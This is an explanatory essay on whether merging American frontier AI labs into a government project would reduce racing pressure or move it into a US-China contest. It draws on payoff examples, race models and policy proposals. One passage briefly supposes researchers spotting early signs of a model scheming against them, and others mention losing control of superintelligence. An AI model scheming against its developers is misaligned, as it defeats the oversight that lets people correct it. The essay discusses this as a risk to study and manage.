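# Would merging American frontier AI labs end the pressure to race, or move it to the contest with China?

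## The proposal to merge the labs, and what it might do to the race

Five companies lead the development of artificial intelligence in the United States as of December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that began as xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) lists all five among its subjects. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips, and each has a reason to hurry because another may get ahead. Some politicians and researchers have suggested combining such companies into one project under the US government, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. People disagree about whether a merger would remove the reason to hurry or only make China the rival instead.

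A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. A merged program is a single effort, led by the US government, that includes the leading American frontier labs. An outsider is any developer, American or foreign, that stays out of the program. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the technology policy writers Schneier and Sanders (2026), puts Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind the leading labs. Those competitors also give away the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

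### Why each company hurries

Racing pressure is the incentive to develop or release AI systems faster, at some loss of safety, because a rival may get there first. The term excludes competition that only makes a product cheaper and haste that has nothing to do with a rival.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Companies A and B are equally close to a system worth 100 to whoever releases it first and nothing to the other. A careful release takes longer and carries a 10% chance of an accident that wipes out the prize. A hurried release carries a 40% chance. If both companies choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, it wins. Company A can then expect the following:

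| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45 | 0 |
| A hurries | 60 | 30 |

A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. Hurrying raises what A can expect from 45 to 60 if B goes slowly, and from 0 to 30 if B hurries. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and each expects 30, although each would have expected 45 if both had gone slowly. Neither company has to be reckless or mistaken about the danger for this to happen.

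The result depends on how bad an accident is for the companies themselves. Suppose each of them also loses 100 in an accident, whoever caused it. Two careful companies now expect 35 each, and a company that hurries against a careful rival expects only 20. Each would go slowly if it could trust the other to do the same. If it expects the other to hurry, it still does better by hurrying, with an expected result of minus 10 instead of minus 40. In this version the problem is mistrust, and a binding agreement could solve it as well as a merger could.

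If A and B merge and the original numbers still apply, the single developer gets 90 from a careful release and 60 from a hurried one, so it chooses the careful release. If a Chinese developer is equally close, the merged program faces the same table of payoffs that A did. But if the Chinese developer is so far behind that the merged program would release first even with a careful release, the merged program can again choose 90 over 60. The effect of a merger therefore depends largely on the lead, meaning the time or capability by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and on whether the leader is willing to use that lead for safety work instead of further progress.

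Something like A's reasoning appears in interviews. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* about how a national AI project might work. One former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew their security was weak but did not fix it, because doing so would mean falling behind in the race and losing their power. He stressed that this was a guess about other people's motives.

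It is harder to tell which rival the companies have in mind. When Senator Chris Murphy met AI companies and venture capitalists in Silicon Valley in March 2025, they told him that everything is worth it to win against China, according to Axios' *Murphy without AI regulation US loses* (2025), but he was skeptical. A merger would remove most of the pressure on the companies if he was right to be skeptical and they mostly fear each other, but rather little if they meant what they told him.

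### What "merging" could mean

The government could nationalize the labs outright, taking ownership and running them. It could instead set up a joint venture under defense contracts, in which the companies keep their owners but put staff, models and chips into a common program with the government as customer. Or it could license one project and give it the computing power that the other labs would have used. Those labs would still exist but could not train frontier models.

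These options would affect rivalry differently. Nationalization could put every team under one chain of command, though it might also leave the old teams intact under new management. A joint venture keeps separate shareholders, who will care about how much their own company gets afterward. A licensed project creates one clear winner, which gives the companies a new reason to compete until the government chooses one.

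Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but explains how it might happen without nationalization, through the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

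The act lets the executive compel private companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for the national defense. It also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to that effort. With both powers, the government could order its own AI work and claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, which would effectively ban outside development. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but says its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

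*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a narrower reading of the act and recommends a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies instead. It says the act mainly requires companies to fill government orders before any others, and is not designed for more intrusive control over what they do. It also considers a fully state-run project very unlikely, because such a project would cost too much and face legal challenges, and the US government has neither the capacity to run one nor a habit of doing so. The government would also need the labs' willing help. This last point seems the strongest, since priority access to chips would not make reluctant researchers inventive.

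In early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune magazine's AI editor, who said this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production pipeline. But it would have bound one company to one customer, without merging Anthropic with OpenAI or stopping the two from competing.

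The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise that found a second Manhattan Project not feasible, given the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. The article proposes a looser arrangement than a merger, modeled on the public-private partnership that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. That partnership backed several vaccine makers at once, so a faithful copy would give the labs public money and leave them racing.

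### Who has proposed it, and why

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reportedly argued for a merger by saying that the United States had one Manhattan Project, not three. That comparison could support merging the labs for two different purposes. One is to stop American labs from pressuring each other to rush. The other is to stop them from wasting talent and chips on parallel efforts, so that the country develops advanced AI sooner.

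Warner's other statements do not suggest that he favors a merger, and they show how much weight he gives to competition with China. In March 2026 he called a proposed halt to data center construction "idiocy" because it "simply means China is going to move quicker" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). In July he presented a package of bills that would set rules for the industry and leave the companies separate (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation, Workers*, 2026). He also said the country can have more AI safety and still win the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race*, 2026).

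The idea of a government project reached a wide audience in June 2024 through an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave it its first official endorsement that November. The commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a passage quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison in March 2025, when he called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* (2025). He wrote in a later post that it "is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. Semafor also reported that in March 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two industry co-authors objected,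 arguing that countries should be as wary of racing for superintelligence as they are of seeking a nuclear monopoly.

Harris and Harris agree with the commission on this point. They ask whether the government should nationalize the labs or contract with them, and their main worry is that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every lab. They also want better control of AI systems, but say it must be balanced against "an imperative for speed". Under their plan, a national project would also disrupt similar projects abroad.

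The 2026 calls for public ownership of AI companies are mostly about money and power. In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders was then working on a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock to a public wealth fund (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported the principle but not the 50% (Euronews, 2026, *Public ownership of AI*). By July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a stake of 5%. A minority stake in several competing companies would not merge them, although Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, calls this nationalization. An owner of half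 of each company could in principle vote to slow them all at once, but Sanders's stated purpose is to share the proceeds.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (who has no connection to the senator's plan) go further. They argue that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn the two companies' research into national labs and run their data centers like public utilities. They want AI that answers to the public. Fewer "perpetually dueling training runs" would be a side benefit, which they value mainly because it would save resources. Their plan covers only two of the five leading labs, so Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would keep competing with the national labs and with each other.

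In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the government should take the companies from their owners, whom he calls oligarchs. Days later, he added in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He is more concerned with who controls a dangerous technology than with how fast it is developed.

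Opponents have noticed the same mixture of motives. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing as the usual reasons for central control of a powerful technology. Easing the race is not listed separately, though it could perhaps come under safety. The motives matter because a merged program whose founders wanted to win would probably not slow down merely because its domestic rivals had gone.

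### What could happen to the pressure

Racing pressure has no unit of measurement, but its practical signs include shorter testing before releases, safety commitments dropped when a rival moves, and a smaller share of staff and chips for safety work. A merger could have several results by these measures, and more than one could occur at once.

Removal means that total racing pressure falls because domestic rivalry has ended. This requires either that no outsider is close behind or that the program's leaders are willing to let their lead shrink. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that they keep the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly if the evidence shows it cannot be done safely. A merger's drawbacks would be harder to justify if pacing, meaning a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance, could achieve the same result by law or agreement, as the more than 1,200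 lab employees in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) hope.

The pressure to race could relocate from firms to governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project would probably alarm other countries, because they could see it as a Manhattan Project for weapons that threaten them. The American government might even describe it that way. Hastings-Woodhouse's own design includes a division to track adversaries' progress and plan for one of them building AGI, so she evidently expects the foreign contest to outlast the domestic one.

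The pressure to race could also move to outsiders, whatever their governments intend. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil-service salaries and let the dissatisfied go elsewhere, which could supply a merged program's competitors with staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the possibility that allied countries, shut out of a US-only project, would put their resources into a joint project able to compete with it. Some of the five labs may also resist merging. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, which comes close to describing a merged program.

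If the pressure to race moved inside the merged program, it would look different to outsiders, who would see only one American lab. Teams that came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might compete over computing power, the director's favor, or whose model becomes the basis for the next one. Such competition is common in large organizations and often harmless, but it becomes racing pressure when a team skips safety work to show results first.

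The last possibility is that a merger increases the total pressure to race. A merged program would have more chips and researchers than any single lab has now, and could move faster. A foreign government that had treated American AI as a commercial matter might respond with a crash program of its own. In the example above, this is the case where the merger causes a distant rival to start catching up, though the merged program could otherwise have safely ignored it.

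## The arguments for removal and for relocation

The best-known argument that a merger would let American developers slow down comes from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of *IV. The Project*, the chapter in which he predicts that the government will have taken charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Most of the chapter is about espionage, military power and who should command superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people.

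### A lead that no single lab can spend

Aschenbrenner focuses on what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He argues that because the labs are startups with the usual commercial incentives, competition could push all of them to race through this period, and some would be willing to neglect safety. The country might prefer to "spend some of our lead" over China on safety problems, but that would require the labs to coordinate. A government project could bring together the best scientists and every available chip, which he thinks would give it a clear lead and some breathing room.

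A hypothetical example shows why coordination matters. Suppose the leading American lab is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only one month ahead of the next American lab. If it stops for two months to fix a safety problem, the other American lab overtakes it, though the United States still leads China. If the American labs merged, the combined developer could use part of the six-month lead to fix the problem without falling behind a domestic rival.

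This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that the labs need to coordinate, which they could do by agreement or under regulation. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow. He expects the intelligence explosion to be more like fighting a war than like developing safety standards, with officials making hard choices every week on ambiguous evidence. In his example, officials must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because some safety measurements look unclear. At the same time, they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model) and is racing ahead.

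This example involves no American competitor, yet the pressure to hurry is just as strong. Aschenbrenner admits that a government project might not handle such a decision competently, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are more hopeful about regulation. In their Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), they expect a merger to mean less racing between Western projects, "but maybe not a lot less" if the alternative is several well-regulated projects. Teams inside the merged program might still compete, and competition between companies can sometimes raise safety standards. They admit that good regulation is hard in such a new field and that, without a merger, it may fail to reduce harmful racing. They also point out that a government that could regulate several labs well would probably also be better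 at running a single project, so it would be unfair to compare well-regulated companies with a badly run merger.

Hadshar and Davidson also posted the note on a forum as *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One commenter objected that rules strict enough to stop the race would have to settle who may train which models and how, which is already a form of centralization. One of the two replied that they use "centralization" only when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. The distinction matters for their main worry, that a merger would concentrate too much power, but it matters less for racing pressure, since a regulator able to make all the labs wait would solve the problem Aschenbrenner describes.

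The same author later became more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects are probably better than one but also better than six. With five leading labs, this would favor merging some of them. Forethought also suggests a single project that does only pre-training and safety testing, while private companies adapt its models and sell them. This would end the domestic race in pre-training, but the companies could still race in later stages of training, which can also add a great deal of capability.

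A merger might reduce the danger even if everyone hurried as much as before. The forum commenter compared each new AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AI systems. If each of five projects independently has a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. Pressure on a single merged project would have to more than quadruple its 5% risk before the merger made things worse. The chances are probably not independent, though, because the labs use similar methods. One of the authors replied that a single responsible lab could also save the rest by finding and sharing a solution, but the commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors.

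### How going faster could reduce the pressure

Forethought treats the size of the American lead as the main influence on racing between the United States and China. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing, because the United States could slow down later and still finish first.

Suppose that at some level of capability, a careful developer would want to pause for eight months of safety work. The table gives the month in which each country reaches that level, again with invented numbers.

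| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American labs stay separate | 24 | 30 | 6 months |
| American labs merge and pool computing power | 18 | 30 | 12 months |
| China centralizes as well | 18 | 24 | 6 months |
| China centralizes and bureaucracy slows the American program | 21 | 24 | 3 months |

With separate labs, the United States cannot finish the safety work before China catches up, even if the labs coordinate perfectly. Pooling the labs' computing power extends the American lead from six months to twelve, which is enough time to finish. If China responds by centralizing its own development, the lead falls back to six months, and delays in the American program could cut it to three.

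Pooling American computing power does not delay China. It lengthens the American lead by bringing the US to the dangerous level six months sooner, so the US has six months less to prepare before that level and six months more after it. That could still be a good exchange. Forethought considers safety work particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human existence. But the time before the dangerous level matters as well as the lead. If China speeds up too and reaches that level in month 24 instead of month 30, the American lead is the same as it was before the merger, and everyone has lost six months of preparation.

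Aschenbrenner could answer that even the three-month lead in the last row is longer than the leading lab's one-month lead over its nearest American rival. A merged program might have more freedom to pause than any company has now, even though the country's lead over China had shrunk. This reply is good if the alternative is five labs that cannot coordinate, but poor if regulation could have let them use the original six-month lead.

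It is also unclear whether pooling computing power would speed up the work. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and does not know whether the extra computing power would make up for this. In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one commenter argued that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and research priorities, and that a single project would probably make these decisions worse than the best of several competing companies would. Another claimed that progress in fusion power slowed drastically once one expensive type of reactor received most of the funding. Someone else replied that funding may have become centralized because fusion was so hard.

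Slower progress would also help by giving safety researchers more time. One author called this a reasonable position but disliked the idea of gaining time through bureaucracy, which would also make the program less competent. If only the American program slowed down, its lead would shrink and the pressure on it would increase.

China's reaction is the most important uncertainty. A commenter argued that China's incentive to steal American models should depend on how capable they are, regardless of whether one company or a national project develops them. The authors answered that putting all of the United States' resources into one project would give Chinese leaders more reason to believe that AGI is the one thing that matters and that the Americans intend to dominate. China would then try harder to build AGI or steal it. The commenter accepted that this was plausible. Neither side had evidence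 about what Chinese leaders think, so this step of the relocation argument is a reasonable guess.

Theft could wipe out the lead. One commenter imagined that a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the models of a single project, or a 33% chance against each of three separate projects because the spy's effort is spread more thinly. The spy would then have about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. These made-up numbers favor a merger, but the authors expected that the government could provide strong security for two to five projects. They also thought a merger might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, before its defenses were ready.

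China might also try to slow the American program, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify racing between the two countries. They think they could be wrong if China cannot get enough computing power to compete, or if the United States is surprisingly efficient at merging its labs.

All of this assumes that a longer lead makes a government feel safer. In a footnote to the forum version, the authors say this is more likely if the winner takes everything, if governments are rational and if they know how far ahead they are. They suspect that irrationality and misjudged leads add noise without making racing more or less likely overall. This seems too optimistic for a secret government program. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says secrecy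 contributed to Cold War panics such as American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", which encouraged arms racing. A merged program that hid its progress from rivals and had to guess at theirs could easily make the same mistake.

### Whether a merged program would stop

A lead reduces risk only if someone decides to use it to slow down. Forethought argues that a merger could make this politically harder. If the government created the merged program to develop AGI before China, any official who proposed a pause would seem to be abandoning the program's purpose. The program could have a longer lead than the separate labs would have had, but the officials running it could be less willing to use that lead.

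Several commenters on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, however, argued that a single project would be easier to stop because fewer people would have to agree to a pause. If researchers saw early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could study the problem before going further, without a competitor overtaking them. The authors agreed that a single project would be easier to stop. The commenter who first made the point added that a government with close control over several projects could perhaps pause them all too.

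Both arguments can be true, because a merger could make a pause easier to carry out but harder to decide on. Much would depend on why the government merged the labs. A commenter suggested that the aim might be to make the technology safe. One author agreed that this would make a difference but thought it much less likely, given how much politicians already talk about beating China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed a national project that was openly meant for racing, which supports the author's view.

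The choice of leader would matter too. One commenter predicted that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Five companies with different leaders give five chances that someone will object, although that person may be unable to stop the others. A merged program would depend on a single director, who could make it cautious or ruin it through recklessness.

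### When a long lead becomes a threat

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for a race between states are also reasons to avoid one. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival.

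On these assumptions, a long American lead could cause a war. Superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American program nearing success as a threat to its existence. Either might strike data centers or chip factories before the program was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping to keep the conflict limited.

The United States would be safe from a Chinese attack if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and there would be no reason to hurry. The United States could try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think the program's energy use, construction and supply chains would give it away. China might also hold back if it still thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Spying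 creates a similar problem, because China keeps up if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

This is the most serious objection to relying on a longer lead. The twelve-month lead looked like the best outcome in the table above, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it could be the most likely to start a war. The objection is weaker if AI improves military power only gradually, because other countries could then keep up without attacking anyone. But in that case the United States would also have less need to race.

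The objection also applies more to the capability itself than to a merger. A private American company on the verge of superintelligence should frighten an informed Chinese government almost as much as a national project would. A merger would also signal national commitment and possibly create a more concentrated target for an attack. So some of the pressure that seems to move from companies to governments after a merger would have existed anyway.

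Katzke and Futerman do not think a race between states is inevitable. They compare it to a trust dilemma, the kind of game that companies A and B faced once an accident also lowered each one's payoff by 100. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, a state expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, even a rather suspicious government should hold back, but this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. For companies A and B, going slowly made sense for each only if the chance that the other would do the same was above two in three.

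Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it chooses to build. It would choose differently if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%, so reliable information about the other side could reduce the pressure to race. A merger that alarmed China into starting a crash program would increase it.

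In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes a different way to keep the race from spreading. An American-led coalition would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments. But they would have to trust a coalition that was about to become far stronger than they were. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change a state's choice when its survival is at stake.

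Katzke and Futerman would rely on verification. Each side could watch for the huge data centers that a superintelligence project would need, with help from whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. These checks could be imperfect as long as they made restraint the better choice. The weak point is the claim that such a project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, because companies can use the same chips and many of the same methods to develop the models they sell and to pursue superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

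### Racing between companies or between states

If a merger replaced a race between companies with a race between states, that might not be an improvement, because states can spend more on a race and can go to war over it. *Should there be just one western AGI project* gives another reason, which is that the American government can regulate its own companies, but nobody can regulate the United States and China in the same way. By that reasoning, the case for a joint American-Chinese project is probably stronger than the case for merging the American labs. Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unlikely that the two countries would agree to a joint project, and Belfield considers one neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

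States have a stronger incentive than companies to avoid accidents, because a government has to answer for much of the harm to its own citizens, while a company does not pay for most of the harm it causes to other people. A race between states may therefore be closer to a trust dilemma than a race between companies is. States would be less tempted to race, but their race would be much harder to end by a binding agreement.

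Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks private companies, a national project, and its recommended allied partnership from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| | Companies | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
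| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield thinks companies race too, because of market competition, impatient shareholders and limited cash. But he ranks a national project below them on racing and peace, because it could alarm other states into racing or threatening conflict, though he considers it safer than the companies. The ranks are his own judgments, and they do not show how large the differences are. A national project might be only slightly worse than the companies on racing and much better on safety, or much worse on racing and only slightly better on safety.

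The United States and its allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so an allied project would have a clear lead and less reason to cut corners. Having to persuade allies and companies first would also make it harder for an American president to plan a surprise attack in secret. The project could also reassure China by sharing redacted versions of its risk assessments.

The remaining private labs would join after a successful pilot. Belfield would not ban them from training frontier models, but manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the allied project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies that stayed out could train smaller models and buy older chips once the project had moved to the next generation. This would end most domestic competition at the frontier, but a good deal of competition would remain just behind it.

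The allied project has the same problem with long leads as a national one. Belfield himself writes that a state with no hope of winning can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten to escalate. Allies might make an agreement easier to reach, but China would still be denied the best chips and could still feel threatened. The project might also be slow, since Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter jet program, which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He expects strict security, with researchers working in windowless rooms without their own phones, to make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

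## Models of how the number of rivals affects safety

The arguments for merging assume that a developer takes more care when it has fewer rivals or a longer lead. Mathematical models can show when that is true. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which recommends encouraging teams to merge. Its formulas mostly support this advice, but in some cases they imply that a merger would bring no safety benefit.

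### How the race works

In one model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and whose AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

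A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let *s* be the leader's safety, *d* its lead in capability over the runner-up, and *e* the enmity. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, so it can expect about *s* − *d* from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *d* is no larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

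The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2.

This formula does not include the number of teams, and teams behind the top two make no difference to the leader. The number still matters because the top two of many teams are usually closer together than the top two of a few.

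### From five teams to two

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two of *n* teams is larger than any given size *t* with probability (1 − *t*)^*n*. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible gaps gives an expected safety of

[1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n* + 1)] / [(*n* + 1)*e*].

This matches the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, which gives the chance of disaster (1 minus expected safety). The paper also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which teams don't know even their own. The table shows expected safety in all three cases.

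| | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know all capabilities | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Each team knows only its own | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| No team knows any | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When capabilities are public, going from five teams to two raises the chance of a safe outcome from 33% to 58%. If enmity doubles at the same time, the chance falls back to 33%. This could happen if the five teams were mostly American companies that could tolerate each other's success, and the remaining two were an American and a Chinese program that could not. In the other two rows, doubled enmity cancels only part of the gain from having fewer teams.

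These figures also assume that precautions slow a team down a great deal. A team with no capability and no precautions would tie with a team that has maximum capability and takes full precautions. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 instead, it matters much more than skimping on precautions, and the figures in the top row become 0.78, 0.90 and 0.81. Doubling enmity then cancels about three quarters of the gain.

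With that wider range, having fewer teams can increase the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception but still think merging is usually the better advice.

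The step from five teams to two also differs from a real merger, which would pool the capability that the labs already have. The formula draws a new capability for the merged program, so the program could turn out worse than every lab that joined it. If four of the five teams merge and the result is exactly as capable as the best of them, expected safety with public capabilities is 0.62 at enmity 0.5 and 0.37 at enmity 1, slightly better than with a new draw. Shared chips could raise these figures further, and bureaucracy could lower them.

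Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, though they note that a more refined model could vary it. Varying it shows more clearly when a merger helps. Suppose the leading American lab has a capability of 0.90, a second American lab has a capability of 0.85 and an enmity of 0.2 toward the leader, and a Chinese developer has a capability of 0.60 and an enmity of 1. Each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity. The limit is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, for the American rival and 0.30/1, or 0.30, for the Chinese developer. The lower limit applies, so merging the two American labs raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.30, even though the lead over the nearest rival grows from 0.05 to 0.30.

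If the Chinese developer were also at 0.85, it would already hold the leader's safety down to 0.05. Merging the American labs would then change nothing unless it made them more capable.

In this model, the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity. With the US in the lead, it depends on how much China fears an American victory, and American fear of a Chinese victory has no effect. An American promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make the race safer in the model if China believed it.

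### Models of competing companies

Economists have since modeled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

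A merger reduces the number of firms but also gives each remaining firm more resources. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number. They conclude that consolidation improves welfare in some environments, which is weaker support for merging than *Racing to the Precipice* offers.

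*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of labs directly. In its model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The probability of catastrophe is 81% with four or five labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. The 75% comes from a scenario Gan uses as a starting point, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

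The result depends on how danger grows with the number of labs. The main version of Gan's model assumes that, at any given pace, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous no matter how many labs it contains. As more labs join, each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and is less willing to slow down. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

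A stronger motive to win can cancel the benefit of fewer labs in this model too. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces its cumulative hazard (roughly, the danger added up over the whole race) by at least 0.050 when there are two labs, or 0.083 when there are three. If each month of head start counted twice as much toward winning, the two-lab threshold would rise to 0.095, so two labs would be less willing to wait than three labs were before.

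### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information tends to make races more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this effect depends on how much luck influences who wins. It models a race between two states in which the one with the lower score sometimes wins. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches its lead divided by enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

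When luck helps decide the race, letting states know each other's capabilities has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In one set of examples with high enmity, the second effect is larger only when a 0.1 lead in score gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, races are safer if states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

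A merger could change how much rivals know about each other's progress, because a government program would probably publish less than companies do. If the merger created a long lead, hiding it could keep a rival racing that would have given up had it known. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the example of the "missile gap" years, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress without proving it. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But if a merger left the two countries almost level, secrecy might be safer.

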